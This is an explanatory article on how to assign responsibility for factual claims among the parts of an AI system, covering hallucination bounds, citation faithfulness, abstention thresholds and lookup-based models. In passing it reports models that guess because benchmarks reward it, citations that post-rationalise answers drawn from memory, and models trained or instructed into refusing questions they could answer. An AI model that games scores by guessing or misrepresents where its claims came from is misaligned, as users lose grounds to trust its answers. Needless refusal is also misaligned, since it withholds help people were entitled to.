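# Deciding which component of an AI system should carry responsibility for factual claims

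## Factual claims, system components and four meanings of responsibility

AI systems that answer questions in ordinary language make factual claims, which are statements about the world that are true or false. These systems include chatbots, the summaries on search pages and the assistants inside office software. The language model that writes the sentences is often only one part of such a system. Other parts look up figures, fetch documents, run calculations or check the draft. These separable parts are called components. Designers have to decide which component should be responsible for each claim, and after an error somebody has to work out which component failed.

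A single sentence can mix claims of very different kinds. Take an invented answer, from an invented system, to a person asking about work in an unnamed county:

> "Unemployment in the county was 4.1% in March, below the state average, so this is a good time to look for work [1]."

This contains a number, a comparison, an inference and a citation. The citation adds a claim that source 1 supports the text before it, but it is unclear whether that means the whole sentence or only the number.

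The figure "4.1%" is true if it matches the official unemployment estimate for the right county and month. The Bureau of Labor Statistics, in its *Local Area Unemployment Statistics Frequently Asked Questions*, defines the unemployment rate as the unemployed share of the labour force. It counts people as unemployed only if they had no work in the survey week, were available for work and had looked for a job in the previous four weeks. The bureau's monthly sample of about 60,000 households misses some counties, so statisticians estimate county rates from payroll data, unemployment insurance records and other sources.

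States' headline unemployment rates are seasonally adjusted to remove the regular effects of weather, holidays and school terms, but county rates generally are not. The Washington Employment Security Department, in *County employment data for March 2026 released* (2026), warns readers not to compare the two directly, and the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Local Unemployment* (2018) tells them to use the unadjusted state rate instead. Ignoring this advice can reverse the result. According to the California Employment Development Department's *California Added 28,700 Jobs in March 2026* (2026), the state's rate that month was 5.3% with adjustment and 5.5% without. Tuolumne County's unadjusted rate of 5.4% was below the state's unadjusted rate but above its adjusted one.

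The inference is even weaker because a low unemployment rate does not make a job search easy. US unemployment was 4.0% in November 2026, down from 4.5% a year earlier. But the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *The Employment Situation* (2026) shows that payrolls were essentially flat (down 6,000) and that 28.0% of the unemployed had been out of work for 27 weeks or more. Another 5.5 million people wanted a job but were not counted as unemployed because they had not looked in the past four weeks or could not start. Marketplace's *The stuck labor market leaves job seekers frustrated* (2026) reported that few workers were quitting, which leaves little room for new hires, though it also reported that job openings were at their highest in more than two years. Whether March was a good time to look for work depends on facts like these and on the person looking.

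Experiments show a similar gap between quoting and inferring. In *Knowing When to Ask*, Radhakrishnan, Chen and colleagues (2024) connected language models to Data Commons, Google's repository of public statistics, and graded the answers claim by claim. About 99% of the numbers the models quoted were accurate, but only 72% to 76% of the conclusions they drew from those numbers were. One answer omitted a country that belonged in a top five, and another treated a median age of 35 as a sign of many young professionals and families. The gap is wide, although the samples were small and the team did most of the grading itself.

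### What each component does

A language model is a program that has learned from a very large body of text which strings of text are likely. It works in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it assigns a probability to each possible next token, and the system picks one, appends it and repeats. No step in this loop involves looking up a record of facts. But the model's weights, the numbers set by training, still hold a great deal of factual information. For example, they make "Paris" far more likely than "Lyon" after "the capital of France is". This store of information is model memory, which researchers call parametric knowledge. It has no individual entries that anyone can open and correct, and its facts come without a source or a date.

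Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, proved that such a model should be expected to make errors even if its training text contains none. Their argument turns writing into a yes-or-no test. Divide all plausible strings into a set V of valid ones and a set E of errors. Then use the model as a classifier: a string passes as valid if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of strings in E. Run this classifier on an even mix of valid training text and random errors, and call the share it gets wrong err_iiv (for "is it valid"). The rate err at which the model itself generates errors then obeys

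err ≥ 2 · err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

The term δ is the gap between the probability that the model gives to all strings above the threshold and the probability that the training distribution gives them. Kalai and colleagues argue that δ is small after pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from raw text. When wrong answers far outnumber right ones, |V|/|E| is small too. That leaves the first term, so a model whose probabilities cannot separate true strings from false ones will write false ones.

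"Why Language Models Hallucinate" uses birthdays as its standard example. No pattern links a person to a date, and each correct date has 364 wrong alternatives. If a fifth of the birthday facts in the training text appear exactly once, a model fresh from pretraining should get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong. The March unemployment rate of a small county is similar. Few documents report it, it can't be inferred from other facts, and a model whose training ended in February cannot have learned it. Later training can teach a model to reply "I don't know", but most tests give no credit for that reply, so developers who tune a model to score well on them reward guessing. When a prompt asked for the birthday of Adam Kalai, the paper's first author, only if known, a leading open model gave three different wrong dates in three attempts.

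A database avoids this by storing facts in a fixed layout and returning either the stored value or nothing. A knowledge graph is a database in which each fact is a triple of entity, relation and value, such as (Tuolumne County, unemployment rate in March 2026, 5.4%). Data Commons, a set of linked knowledge graphs, holds more than 2.5 trillion triples. The language model queries such a database through a tool call. It writes a request in an agreed format, ordinary software carries out the request, and the result is added to the model's input. In Radhakrishnan and colleagues' system, the request is a plain English question. Other software identifies the variable ("unemployment rate"), the place and any operation such as a ranking, matches the variable and the place to identifiers in the database, and fills in a query template. A mistake in any of these steps can fetch the wrong fact even if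 the database has no errors.

A retriever searches documents instead of fields. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), the system adds what the retriever finds to the model's input before the model answers. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) used RAG in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*. They split Wikipedia into 100-token passages, selected 30 passages per question with a standard search formula, reordered them with a second model, and gave the language model the best five. The model can then write from those passages, but it can also write from memory without using them.

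The last component, a verifier, is a program or model that judges whether a claim is true or whether given evidence supports it. *The Open Source Economic Index of AI Adoption and Capability* (2026) includes the instructions for one. A language model receives an agent's answer and every tool result the agent obtained (an agent is a model that works through a task by calling tools). It sorts the claims into grounded and ungrounded and gives an overall score. An accurate report of a tool error counts as grounded, while detailed facts in an answer that involved no tool calls count as probable fabrication.

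### The invented answer in a system that has all of them

Suppose the person asked, "Is this a good time to look for work in my county?" The language model writes a tool call for the county's March rate, and the database returns 4.1%, unadjusted. For the state rate, the retriever finds a press release and returns the paragraph with the headline rate, 4.3%. The release also has a note explaining that this rate is seasonally adjusted and should not be compared with county rates, but the note is in a later passage that the retriever does not return. (The real Washington release also puts its warning under a separate heading.) The unadjusted state rate, 3.9%, appears in neither result.

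The language model has 4.1 and 4.3 in its input and writes "below the state average". It then adds "so this is a good time to look for work", which is not in any tool result. The phrase comes from model memory, where low unemployment and good prospects often occur together. The model cites [1], the press release.

The verifier passes the county figure, which matches the database, and the comparison, since 4.1 is less than 4.3. No source supports the advice, so a strict verifier would flag it. But the *Economic Index* instructions treat generic knowledge as neutral, and a verifier that classed the advice as generic knowledge would let it through. The person then reads a false comparison, because on like-for-like figures the county is above the state average, at 4.1% against 3.9%.

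### Four meanings of "responsible"

Four different parties are responsible for that false comparison, each in a different sense of the word.

| Meaning | Definition | For the false comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Supplier | The component whose output fixes what the claim says | The language model, which wrote "below" |
| Checker | A component or person able to block, change or flag the claim before anyone relies on it | The verifier |
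| Fault | The error, located in a component, that made the claim false | The retriever's, which dropped the note on seasonal adjustment |
| Answerability | The duty of a person or organisation to correct, explain or pay for the false claim | The company that runs the service |

These assignments hold for only one claim. In the same sentence, the database supplied the number and model memory supplied the advice. Fault is also the assignment most open to dispute. An engineer might place it in the design, arguing that no system should compare rates from two sources without checking that they are the same kind of rate. The verifier's lapse is different because it let out a claim that was already false.

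This scheme adapts the one in *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (2023), where Porter, Ryan and colleagues follow the legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart in separating causal responsibility, role-responsibility, legal liability and moral responsibility. Supplying and checking fall under role-responsibility. Fault is narrower than their causal responsibility, which covers any necessary element of a set of conditions sufficient for the outcome. By that definition, the database helped to cause the false comparison, since there would have been nothing to compare without its 4.1%, yet its figure was correct and no one would repair it. Answerability covers duty, liability and moral accountability. Another list, the Edinburgh Declaration on Responsibility for Responsible AI, as *Bad, mad, and cooked* (2022) summarises it, has five types of responsibility, the extra one being the trustworthiness of a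 person or organisation.

Only people and organisations can be answerable. Porter and colleagues point out that no legal system treats an AI system as a legal person. They add that AI systems are not moral agents, because they cannot choose to act otherwise than they do. A component can therefore have tasks but not duties. The claim about moral agency is contested in philosophy, but the practical point depends little on it. Engineers can repair a retriever, yet it has no money to compensate anyone and no standing to issue a correction.

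In the survey behind *Human Perceptions on Moral Responsibility of AI* (2021), on AI advice in bail decisions, participants assigned blame and liability to AI systems and humans to a similar degree, but assigned tasks and obligations more to humans. This is nearly the reverse of Porter's scheme. These views do not make a program able to pay, but they show how easily a company could deflect a complaint onto "the AI", an evasion that Porter and colleagues warn about. They also describe the opposite danger, in which the nearest human is blamed for a failure earlier in the process. For example, a careers adviser who reads the invented answer aloud to a client is formally a checker, but has only the finished sentence and a link, and so has little chance of noticing that two rates were of different kinds. The legal requirements for providers and users are a separate matter from who can bear a duty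 at all.

### True, supported, and drawn from the source

A reader who sees [1] after a claim is likely to assume three separate things: that the claim is true, that the source supports it, and that the system got it from that source.

In *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models*, Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues (2021) proposed a simple test for support. A source P supports a statement s if an ordinary listener would agree that "According to P, s". The statement must first make sense by itself, so it has to name the county instead of saying "the county", and give a year with "March". The test deliberately leaves out whether P is right. The 99% accuracy that Radhakrishnan and colleagues found for quoted numbers also measures support, because their graders compared each number with the table retrieved from Data Commons. It measures truth only so far as Data Commons is correct.

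A statement is drawn from a source when the source causes the model to generate it. *ContextCite* (2024) calls such sources "contributive" and sources that support a statement "corroborative". *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models* (2023) notes that corroboration does not depend on the model, because the same sources would support the same words if another model produced them. Anyone who has the statement and the source can therefore check for support. Finding the cause requires access to the system or experiments on it, and the wording of an answer can mislead readers about where it came from. *Earth AI* (2025) reports that, in tests of an agent for geographic questions, answers about heavily reported events could imply direct analysis of data when the agent had pieced together search results and news articles.

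Each property can hold without the other two. In an example from Wallat and colleagues, only the truth property holds. A system answers from memory that the capital of Germany is Berlin, and cites a document that mentions only Berlin's nightlife.

A source can support a claim that is neither true nor drawn from it, but only if the source is wrong. For example, a county web page might still show last year's rate of 4.1% under this year's heading. A model that learned last year's rate from other texts could write 4.1% as this year's rate and attach the page afterwards. The page supports this false claim, but the model did not get it from the page.

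A claim can also be drawn from its source and be neither true nor supported. In California's county table, Tulare (11.5%) is directly above Tuolumne (5.4%), so a system that read one row too high would report 11.5% for Tuolumne. The figure comes from the cited table, but the table contradicts the claim. Wallat and colleagues call a citation faithful only if the document was among those retrieved, supports the statement, and causally affected it. "Drawn from" covers only the causal condition, and this citation would not be faithful because it fails the support condition.

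The hardest case to notice is a claim that is true and supported by the cited source but did not come from it. If the system in the Berlin example answers from memory but cites a document that does name Berlin as the capital, its output is identical to that of a system that read the document. Wallat and colleagues call this kind of citation post-rationalisation. It does little harm for capitals, but it matters for a monthly statistic because the model's memory will be out of date once the page changes in April.

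In the invented answer, the number is correct and came from the database, but the citation points to the press release. A reader who opens [1] to check the number will find the state's 4.3% and no figure for the county.

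## Which claims a model should look up, answer from memory or decline

The county's 4.1% in the invented answer came from a database, but a language model can always write a figure without consulting anything. Looking up a claim is sometimes a waste of time, and for some claims no available source is good enough. The usual argument for having the model supply the wording and get the facts from elsewhere rests on three premises, each true up to a point. A model cannot reliably distinguish what it remembers from what merely sounds right, its weights can hold only so many facts, and people can inspect and correct an external record.

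### Telling memories from plausible falsehoods

Kalai and colleagues derived a lower bound on a model's rate of false statements from how well its probabilities separate valid strings from errors. Suppose a person's birthday appears nowhere in the training text and the model gives all 365 dates the same probability, 1/365. The cut-off for classifying a date as valid is 1/364, because there are 364 wrong dates, so the classifier rejects every date. It is right about the false dates and wrong about the true one, which gives an error rate of one half on an even mix of true and false examples. The bound is twice that rate, minus |V|/|E| (the ratio of valid to false dates, here 1/364), minus δ, which is zero because no date passes the cut-off. The result is 99.7%, the same to one decimal place as the model's actual error rate of 364/365.

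The bound is informative only when δ is small, and pretraining tends to keep it small. If the model gave too much or too little total probability to the strings above the cut-off, rescaling those probabilities would reduce its training loss, which pretraining minimises. Later training does not keep δ small in this way. Kalai and colleagues point out that anyone could build a system that never states a falsehood by combining a table of questions and answers with a calculator and having it reply "I don't know" to everything else. The theorem therefore describes models straight after pretraining, and leaves open whether a finished model can learn to recognise what it doesn't know.

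Some evidence suggests that models already carry much of the information needed to decide whether to answer or decline. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, gave ten open models a mixture of answerable and unanswerable questions. Before the model wrote anything, they measured the margin between its score for the most likely first token of an answer and its score for the most likely first token of a reply such as "I don't know". When an answerable question was paired with an unanswerable one, the margin favoured answering more strongly for the answerable question about 81% of the time on average. But the margin still favoured answering on 27% of the unanswerable questions, with a range from 11% for the best model to 41% for the worst.

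The team traced the decision to a small set of components in each network, typically about 5% of those they examined. Components in the earlier layers made an answer more likely, and later ones made it less likely, but often too weakly. A small classifier using the activity of these components chose correctly 12.2 percentage points more often than the margin did. For these models, at least, the premise should therefore be that they often answer even when their internal state indicates that they shouldn't. The models are small, though, with 3 to 14 billion parameters. Many of the test questions were also unanswerable because no definite answer exists or because the text supplied did not contain one, which is a different problem from recalling a date unreliably.

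### How many facts fit in the weights

The clearest theoretical case for lookups comes from Houliston, Odonnat and colleagues (2025), in *Provable Benefits of In-Tool Learning for Large Language Models*. They treat a fact as a name, an attribute and a value, and ask how large a model must be to memorise any possible table of such facts. If the model has P parameters of b bits each, then

P ≥ (|N| / b) · Σₐ log₂|Vₐ|

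Here |N| is the number of names, |Vₐ| is the number of possible values for attribute a, and the sum runs over the attributes. The proof is a counting argument. P parameters of b bits allow at most 2^(bP) different models, and each possible table requires a different model. The required model size therefore grows in proportion to the number of facts.

Each made-up biography in their test data has one of 7 birthplaces, 16,800 birth dates, 213 addresses and 100 occupations, which comes to about 31 bits per person. In practice, a parameter holds far less than its nominal size. The common estimate of 2 bits per parameter comes from experiments on synthetic facts by Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li, and Morris and colleagues later estimated about 3.6, according to *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Bojie Li, 2026). At 2 bits per parameter, each invented person takes up about 16 parameters.

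Houliston and colleagues proved that a transformer (the standard design for language models) with at most eight layers can answer questions about people by querying a database table of any length. It identifies the attribute in the question, writes the matching query, copies the person's name into it, and copies the returned value into the answer. The model's size depends only on the number of attributes, not on the number of people.

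They then trained very small models, with 2,000 to 600,000 parameters, to test this. Models that had to memorise needed about eight more parameters for each extra fact. Models with a database stopped needing more parameters at around 1,000 facts. With fewer facts, they tended to memorise the answers even though they could look them up, and they did badly when given a new database.

The team also taught up to 50,000 facts to existing models with 135 million to 8 billion parameters. Memorising them lowered the models' scores on a test of choosing plausible sentence endings, especially for the smaller models. Learning to write queries barely affected the scores and took fewer than 20 training steps. Answering from memory still takes less computation and time, because the model doesn't have to write a query or wait for a reply.

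This is strong evidence about how many parameters a model needs to store facts, but it is little evidence about the accuracy of real lookups, because the proof assumes a database that returns the right value for every well-formed query. Very large models also have enough room for ordinary facts. Li cites an estimate that a model with about a trillion parameters could memorise all of Wikidata, a large public knowledge graph, given 100 passes through the data. Some open models are already bigger than that. Data Commons is much larger, and its 2.5 trillion triples would fill roughly ten trillion parameters at the same rate as the invented biographies, though real statistics are less independent and less uniform than invented ones.

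The limit matters most for obscure facts. Li tested models on increasingly obscure questions. When asked about computer scientists with 10 to 50 citations, even a model with 1.6 trillion parameters could not reliably name each person's field and one real piece of their work. Newer models had no detectable advantage over older ones of the same size. Better training methods have packed more reasoning ability into fewer parameters, but they don't seem to have done the same for facts that can't be deduced from other facts.

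### Facts a model stores but fails to recall

A wrong answer does not prove that the fact is missing from the weights. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested storage and recall separately, using 2,150 facts from Wikipedia and 13 models. To test storage, they gave a model the article's text up to the fact and had it complete the sentence or answer a question about the fact. They counted a fact as stored if the model was right in most of its gradable attempts at either task. They counted it as known if the model passed four questions without the article, two in each direction. For example, the model had to say where Oasis played their first gig and which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club.

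The leading models in the test, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, stored 95% to 98% of the facts. When they answered without reasoning first, they could not recall 25% to 33%. Reasoning before answering recovered 40% to 65% of the facts that models stored but did not directly know. The leading models were only slightly less likely to store obscure facts than popular ones, but their recall of obscure facts was often more than 25 percentage points lower.

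This is a serious objection to the storage premise. If the fact is already in the weights, some extra thinking may replace a lookup, and a bigger model may not help. But the definitions widen the gap between storage and knowledge, because a fact counted as stored after one success out of two tasks and as known only after four out of four. Calderon and colleagues also chose only facts that do not change over time, and took them all from a source that developers are likely to favour in training, so the March unemployment rate of a small county would not have qualified. A system also cannot tell from a failed answer whether the fact is stored. When a model uses thinking to answer a question about a fact it does not store, it may be making an educated guess, and Calderon and colleagues consider such answers less reliable.

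The strongest reason to use an external record for a fact that changes is that someone can correct it. If statisticians revise the county's rate, an editor changes one field and every later query returns the new value. Correcting the rate in the model's weights means more training, with side effects like those Houliston and colleagues measured. This advantage depends on someone keeping the record up to date and on the system finding the right entry. An error in a shared record also reaches every system that queries it.

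### How sure is sure enough

Whatever the source, the system needs a rule for when to answer at all. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, declining (researchers call this abstention) earns 0, and a wrong answer costs L points. If p is the chance of being right, answering earns p − (1 − p)L on average. That is better than declining only if

p > L / (1 + L)

With a penalty of 1 for a wrong answer, the system should answer if it is more than 50% likely to be right. A penalty of 3 raises the threshold to 75%, and a penalty of 9 raises it to 90%. With no penalty the threshold is zero, so any guess with some chance of being right is better than declining.

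Most benchmarks don't penalize wrong answers. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from SimpleQA, a test of 4,326 short factual questions. OpenAI's o4-mini answered almost all of them and got more than three quarters wrong. It still scored slightly higher on accuracy than GPT-5-mini, which made far fewer errors because it often declined to answer.

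One proposal is to state the penalty for a wrong answer in the question. In a test of four models from 2025 (Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5), the models declined more often as the penalty rose, but not often enough. With penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero, which is worse than if they had replied "I don't know" to every question. Having the model answer each question twice and decline if the two answers disagreed improved the score under every stated penalty. It lowered ordinary accuracy, however, because it removed some right answers as well as wrong ones.

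L depends on the consequences of a wrong answer. Kalai and colleagues observe that inventing the meaning of an acronym does less harm than misstating how many people a lift can carry. A model therefore cannot work out L from the question alone, and the people who run the service should choose it.

### Choosing between memory, a lookup and declining

With an external source available, the system has three options. Let m be the chance that the model's memory is right. Let c be coverage, the chance that the source contains the fact and can return it, and let a be the chance that a returned value is right. Answering from memory then scores m − (1 − m)L. A lookup scores

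c · [a − (1 − a)L] + (1 − c) · (the better of 0 and the memory score)

The last part covers lookups that return nothing, after which the system can still answer from memory or decline. The figures below are invented. They use a penalty of 3 and ignore the time and money a lookup takes.

| Claim | Memory right (m) | Coverage (c) | Lookup right (a) | Score from memory | Score from lookup | Best choice |
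|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The capital of France | 99% | 98% | 98% | 0.96 | 0.92 | Memory |
| The county's unemployment rate in March | 10% | 90% | 96% | −2.60 | 0.76 | Look up |
| Vacancies this week at a small local firm | 5% | 10% | 60% | −2.80 | −0.06 | Decline |

The model should answer the capital from memory, because looking it up adds a small risk of a garbled query and gains nothing. For the unemployment rate, it should consult the database and decline if it finds no entry. For the vacancies, a search might well return a number, but the system should not present it as fact if it is only 60% likely to be right, because the threshold is 75%.

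These choices depend on L. If wrong answers carry no penalty, the best policy for the vacancies is to search and then guess. If the penalty for a wrong unemployment rate is more than 24 points, even a 96% reliable database isn't good enough to quote without another check. The choices also depend on the database flagging missing figures. If the query returns February's rate without a label whenever the March figure is missing, and that rate is wrong for March, the lookup's score falls from 0.76 to 0.46. Total coverage looks perfect in this case because every query returns something.

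### When the router is wrong

Routing means making this choice for each claim. The router is usually the language model itself, and it has to estimate m, c and a without having the answer.

Houliston and colleagues name Toolformer, which Schick and colleagues introduced in 2023, among the models behind the move towards tools. Its training offers an early solution to the routing problem. Schick and colleagues had a language model insert possible tool calls into ordinary text, ran the calls, and kept only those whose results made the next words easier to predict. They then trained the model on the text with those calls included. This method can find places where the model's memory is weak only because the true continuation is available for comparison. When a user asks a new question, the model has to recognise by itself when its memory is unreliable. Developers have since gone further and pretrained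 models to leave facts to a database.

A router loses far more points by overrating the model's memory than by underrating it. Suppose it estimates that the model's memory of the county's rate is 95% reliable, when the true figure is 10%. Memory then appears to score 0.80, slightly better than the lookup, so the system skips the database. The real expected score is −2.60, about 3.4 points worse than looking it up. If the router instead underrates the model's memory of the French capital and looks it up needlessly, it loses only 0.04 points. With penalties like these, a system should search when the reliability of its memory is uncertain, provided that the search takes little time and money and the source is good. The results of Nguyen and colleagues suggest that small models often overrate their memory. They measured whether models decline, not whether they search, but a model that tends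 to answer questions beyond its knowledge would probably also skip some of the searches it needs.

Instructions to abstain can make a model refuse questions it could answer. *Hallucination as Output-Boundary Misclassification* (Hintsanen, 2026) reports a small test in which older OpenAI models were told to abstain when they lacked sufficient evidence. GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini stopped giving unsupported answers but also refused one of the ten questions they could have answered. Hintsanen also tried an automatic gate that scored each response from 0 to 1 on three measures: how much repeated attempts agreed, how consistent the answer was when the question was rephrased, and how many of its main words appeared in the supplied text. The gate blocked responses that averaged below 0.45, so a high score on one measure could make up for a low score on another. It let through all ten good answers. But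 when two supplied sources contradicted each other and the models should have declined, it let through seven answers out of ten, because the model had picked one side and stuck to it. Asking a model the same question twice has the same weakness, since a model can be consistently wrong.

Training offers finer control than instructions over when a model declines to answer. Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, used reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to produce outputs that earn a high reward. On four-option questions from medical entrance exams, a right answer earned 1, a wrong answer −1, and "I don't know" a fixed reward r. Answering therefore has a higher expected reward than "I don't know" if the chance of being right exceeds (1 + r)/2.

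With r set to 0.3, which puts the threshold at 65%, Qwen-3-4B declined 41% of the questions. Its wrong answers fell from 32.5% to 10.3%, and its right answers fell from 67.5% to 48%. Losing 19.5 percentage points of right answers to remove 22.2 points of wrong ones is worthwhile if a wrong answer does at least 0.88 times as much harm as a right answer does good, a condition that medical questions seem to meet easily.

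The same reward made the smaller Granite-3.3-2B decline every question. Before training, it had been right only 46.8% of the time, so declining everything scored better under these rewards than answering everything, but it also meant declining questions the model could have got right. On open-ended maths problems, Granite still declined none after training, because it had almost never written "I don't know" beforehand and the reward had almost nothing to reinforce. Each test used only about 100 questions, so small differences between these figures mean little, but the reward clearly has to suit the model.

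### Voting deadlines

Questions about how to vote should be easy to route. Election officials set and publish the registration deadline, so there is a record to check. Dates change from one election to the next, so a model's memory of them is unreliable, and a voter who relies on a wrong date may lose the chance to vote. By the rule above, the system should look the date up and decline to give one if it cannot find it.

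Before the US midterms of November 2026, chatbots often got questions about voting wrong. The nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good commissioned a study of seven AI products, which Gardner (2026) presents in *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information*. In an October sample, 13.9% of answers about voting logistics stated an inaccurate or outdated fact, and 5.9% could have misled a voter, for example into missing a deadline. Claude was wrong or outdated in one answer in three, Copilot in one in four and ChatGPT in one in ten. In one case Claude gave registration deadlines for a Michigan district that were later than the real ones, according to Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026).

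McQue (2026) reported the companies' replies in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*, a story for the US broadcaster NPR. Anthropic said that some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test used its developer interface. The nonprofit replied that it had found comparable results on the web version. Microsoft said it had improved Copilot's election answers. Bot Mutiny, which summarised the story, adds that OpenAI also disputed parts of the findings and that Meta gave only a general statement.

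These errors did not come from a lack of sources. Answers across the whole study, which also covered candidates and their policies, had about ten citations each. Gardner does not break the errors down by component, so a wrong date could have come from the model's memory, an old web page or a misreading of a current one. Every product was asked the same questions, so the large differences between them suggest that design matters a great deal. An official record on the web is of little use if the system relies on something else.

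As a rough guide, the answering rule implies that a product that is wrong one time in ten does more good than harm if a wrong answer is less than nine times as bad as a right one is good, assuming all its other answers are right. Claude was wrong one time in three, which lowers the limit to two. Many people would consider the harm of missing a registration deadline well above that limit, and for them a link to the election office would have been better than Claude's answers in this sample.

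But declining can also harm users, even though the rule scores it at zero. In the same study, 32% of voting questions in Spanish ended in a refusal, an error or no answer, compared with 14% of the same questions in English. In Spanish-language tests, only 15% of citations to official sources led to a page in Spanish. A voter who reads only Spanish and gets no answer may struggle to find one elsewhere, so a service that declines should at least link to an official page the voter can read.

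## Taking facts from a database or knowledge graph

An official record helps only if the system consults it, finds the right entry and reports it correctly. Developers have connected language models to databases in several ways, which leave different amounts of this work to the model. The most radical is to train the model from the start to look facts up, so that it memorises as few as possible.

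### Training a model to depend on a database

Zhao, Zalouk and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-training Limited Memory Language Models with Internal and External Knowledge*, built models of this kind, which they call limited memory language models (LMLMs). They began with about 3 billion tokens of Wikipedia text. GPT-4o marked the facts in 1,000 documents, and a second model filtered out the tenth of the annotations that it predicted worst. A third model learned from the rest and annotated the whole text. Each annotation goes just before the words that state the fact:

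> Napoleon was born on [Napoleon, Birth Date → August 15, 1769] August 15, 1769.

The bracket holds an entity, a relation and a value, though the real data uses special markers instead of brackets and arrows. The team copied these triples into a database, which came to 54.6 million entries.

Training then works as it does for any language model, except that the returned value does not count. The loss, which training minimises, is

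L = −Σₜ mₜ · log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

Here xₜ is the token at position t, and p is the probability the model gave it. The switch mₜ is 0 for the returned value and the marker that closes the bracket, and 1 for everything else. Training therefore rewards the model for writing the query "Napoleon, Birth Date" in the right place, but not for guessing the date inside the bracket. The model still has to predict the date after the bracket, but by then it can copy the date from its input.

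When the finished model completes a query, software compares the query with the database entries by similarity of meaning. If the closest entry is similar enough, the software inserts its value and the model continues writing. Because the wording doesn't have to match exactly, "Date of Birth" can find "Birth Date", but the software also sometimes fetches the wrong entry.

The main accuracy test measures the share of individual facts in generated biographies that a trusted source supports. An LMLM with 382 million parameters scored 31.9%, against 14.0% for a model of the same design trained on the same text without lookups. Llama 2, with 7 billion parameters, scored 34.0%. On PopQA, a set of questions about obscure people and things, the LMLM answered 50.8% correctly and the ordinary model 22.7%. Scores on general tests of language understanding stayed about the same. These gains are large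 for such a small model, but more than two thirds of the facts in its biographies still lacked support.

Zhao and colleagues also tried moving only some of the facts into the database, starting with those an ordinary model had the most trouble learning. Factual precision kept rising as they moved more, up to the full set. For models this small, looking up even the easy facts worked better, although a large model can safely answer many of them from memory.

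Removing a fact takes one deletion from the database. To test this, the team used TOFU, a benchmark with 4,000 questions and answers about 200 invented authors, and deleted the database entries for 5% of the data. On the deleted facts, the model then showed no statistically significant difference from one that had never been given them. Its performance on everything else held up, whereas a leading method that retrains the weights to remove facts also damaged facts it was supposed to keep.

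Real facts are harder to remove completely, because the model may have learned them from text that the annotators missed or may be able to guess them. With its database switched off, the 382-million-parameter LMLM still completed 38.5% of the factual sentences in the T-REx test, compared with 58.1% with the database on. Deleting a fact from the database therefore doesn't guarantee that the model can't state it.

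Zhao and colleagues also compared an LMLM with retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). All the models below have 355 million parameters, and the scores are percentages.

| Model | Biographies | T-REx | PopQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 as OpenAI released it | 15.2 | 28.4 | 19.1 |
| The same model with RAG | 20.1 | 75.8 | 37.5 |
| GPT-2 design trained on the team's Wikipedia text, no lookups | 14.4 | 44.9 | 21.4 |
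| LMLM trained on the annotated version of that text | 23.9 | 58.7 | 52.0 |

The LMLM did better than RAG on biographies and obscure entities. RAG did much better on T-REx, whose sentences come word for word from Wikipedia, so searching Wikipedia nearly always finds the answer. But some of these differences may come from the training text. Zhao and colleagues describe the RAG baseline as controlled, yet its starting figures are those of OpenAI's released GPT-2, which was trained on different text. The proper baseline would have been their own ordinary model, in the third row, which was already 16.5 points better than the released model on T-REx without any retrieval.

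### Searching with the model's internal state

An LMLM can look up only facts that fit the pattern of entity, relation and value, and its short query leaves out most of the surrounding text. A follow-up paper, *Co-LMLM* (Feldman, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), removes both restrictions. The model writes a single marker where a fact belongs. The network's hidden state at that marker, a list of numbers computed from all the text so far, serves as the query. Software finds the stored entry with the most similar list of numbers and inserts its value, a span of text copied verbatim from a source document. Each entry also records which document it came from.

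Gemini 3.1 Pro first annotated 60,000 documents, and two smaller models were trained on its annotations. One marks where each fact begins and ends in the training text, so it can choose a bad span but cannot produce a value that isn't in the text. The other writes a question that the span answers. These questions are needed only for training, which teaches the main model to produce similar hidden states for a fact's position in a document and for the matching question.

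The lookup training uses a contrastive loss, which rewards the model for telling a matching pair from mismatched ones. Let fᵢ be the hidden state where fact i belongs and qᵢ the hidden state for its question, both scaled to length 1. For a batch of facts and questions, the loss for fact i is

ℓᵢ = −log [ exp(fᵢ·qᵢ / τ) / Σₖ exp(fᵢ·qₖ / τ) ]

The sum runs over all the questions in the batch, and τ is 0.07. Suppose there are two questions, and the right one's similarity to the fact's position is 0.8 and the wrong one's is 0.5. The small τ magnifies this difference, so the fraction is about 0.99 and the loss is close to zero. If the similarities were swapped, the loss would be about 4.3, and training would push the right pair together and the wrong pair apart. Feldman and colleagues average this loss with its mirror image, which starts from the question and picks out the fact. They multiply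 the result by 0.25 and add it to the ordinary loss for predicting text. As in an LMLM, the ordinary loss ignores the returned values.

The store built from Wikipedia has about 240 million entries, while an improved version of the earlier LMLM method extracted about 145 million from the same text. Adding a large collection of educational web pages brings the new store to about 2.2 billion entries. This increase made the model only slightly worse at predicting simple encyclopaedia articles, which suggests that the extra entries rarely interfered with its predictions.

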